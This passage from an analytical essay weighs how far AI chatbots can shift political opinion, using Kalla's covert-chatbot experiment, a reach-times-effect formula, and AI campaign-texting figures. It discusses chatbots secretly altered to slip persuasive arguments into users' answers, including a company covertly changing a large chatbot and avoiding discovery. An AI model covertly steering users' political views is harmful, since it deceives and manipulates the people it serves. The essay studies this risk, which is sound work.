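Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a strong argument against treating "21 percentage points" as a forecast of how much chatbots will shift public opinion. How far the argument applies beyond this experiment depends on why the covert effect was so small.

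One possibility is that the subject rarely came up. A field experiment normally counts everyone assigned to a treatment, including people who spent eight weeks asking about recipes. The same average of 0.034 is compatible with very different effects on the people who did hear the arguments:

| Share of people who heard the arguments | Average effect on those people |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.034 |
| 50% | 0.07 |
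| 25% | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.34 |

If only a tenth of participants raised the policy, the covert arguments affected those participants about as much as the overt conversation affected the third group. The experiment would then mostly show that people seldom talk to a chatbot about that economic policy, and the effect could be several times larger for a subject they often ask about, such as their health. If nearly everyone heard the arguments, covert persuasion is weak, and the conclusion is more likely to hold for other topics.

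Timing may explain some of the difference too. A covert argument in the first week had almost two months to fade, while the overt conversation came at the end. If the covert arguments were spread evenly over eight weeks and lost half their effect each month, a little over half of their combined effect would remain at the end. Fading at that rate couldn't explain a tenfold gap by itself.

Concealing the attempt to persuade probably matters less than the amount of argument. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Belief fell by 9.1 points when they were told, an estimated 1.8 points less than under the standard procedure (95% credible interval from 6.1 less to 2.5 more). When the model had to argue without facts, belief fell by only 3.8 points. A covert chatbot that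 adds a remark or two to an answer about household bills can present far fewer facts than a persuader with ten minutes on one subject.

People also start political conversations with chatbots on their own. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults, depending on the question, had used AI for election information. For the study it reports, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions in their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. When its memory of past conversations was turned on, its answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Kalla's chatbot pushed in the opposite direction, so his experiment is better evidence about an AI altered to change opinions than about one that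 reinforces them.

Kalla's study also measured attitudes among people who heard arguments against their own view. In the petition experiments, the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed. A chatbot that reminded a policy's supporters to sign, donate or vote might have a larger effect on politics than one that argued with the policy's opponents, but we can't tell from Kalla's result how large that effect would be.

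### Effect and reach

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. People have to receive a message before they can accept it. Adding the loss over time gives a simple formula for the average shift in the population that a campaign targets:

average shift = share who have the conversation × effect per conversation × share of the effect that remains

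Survey experiments estimate the second term. They pay people to take part, so the first is close to 1.

Campaign texting gives an idea of how often people engage with political chatbots outside surveys. In October 2026, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported on US campaigns that use chatbots to text voters. By its own count, Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million messages that led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 per 100 texts. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts and had conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7 per 100 texts.

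For the second term we can use the US election trial of 2025. Rand told AFP that about one in 25 respondents there switched their voting intention, and that about a third of the persuasive effect was left a month later:

| | Texts | Conversations | Switch at once | Still switched after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political | 3,000,000 | 35,000 | 1,400 | about 470 |
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 | 400 | 16 | about 5 |
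| If everyone texted by Vector had replied | 3,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 |

This calculation assumes that:

- each text went to a different person;
- every conversation was an attempt to persuade someone who preferred the other candidate;
- people who answer a text are as persuadable as paid participants;
- voting intentions fade as fast as attitudes and turn into votes.

The second assumption is too generous, because some of these chatbots mainly record what voters care about, and supporters reply too. The third could be wrong in either direction. Many people who reply may send only a line or two, but the firm says 10% to 20% stay in the conversation for at least an hour, compared with about six minutes in the election trial.

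Even with these assumptions, the conversations would change about one voting intention for every 2,100 texts, falling to one for every 6,400 after a month. A campaign that doubled its reply rate would gain as much as one that doubled the persuasiveness of its model. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly suggest in both of their papers that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for large-scale influence.

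AI can increase the number of people a campaign talks to as well as the effect of each conversation. One person would need more than 8,000 hours, or over four years of full-time work, to hold 35,000 conversations of 14 minutes each, the median length in the expert-persuader trials. Without a chatbot, a small campaign may realistically have no conversations, in which case the AI's effect compared with a control chat matters more than its lead over champion debaters.

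Kalla's two results also compare differently under this formula, because the 21-point effect is per conversation, while the 1-point effect already includes reach by averaging over people who may never have raised the subject. If a campaign offered the overt conversation by text and 1.2% of recipients took part, the average shift among everyone texted would be about 0.25 points, less than the estimate for the covert chatbot. Even a 1-point effect could matter when it applies to everyone who uses a product. On that estimate, a company that secretly altered a chatbot with 100 million users could change a million answers about a policy, though the true effect may be zero and the company would have to avoid discovery.

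Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the persuasion found in studies has not carried over to the real world, because there is no evidence of it there even though any campaign could use the tools. Simon is more cautious, claiming that carrying it over may be harder than the trials suggest. But if Vector's conversations had worked as well as those in the US election trial, they would have changed the voting intentions of about 0.05% of the people it texted. No poll or election result could show a change that small, so we can infer little from the lack of visible effects about how persuasive each conversation is.
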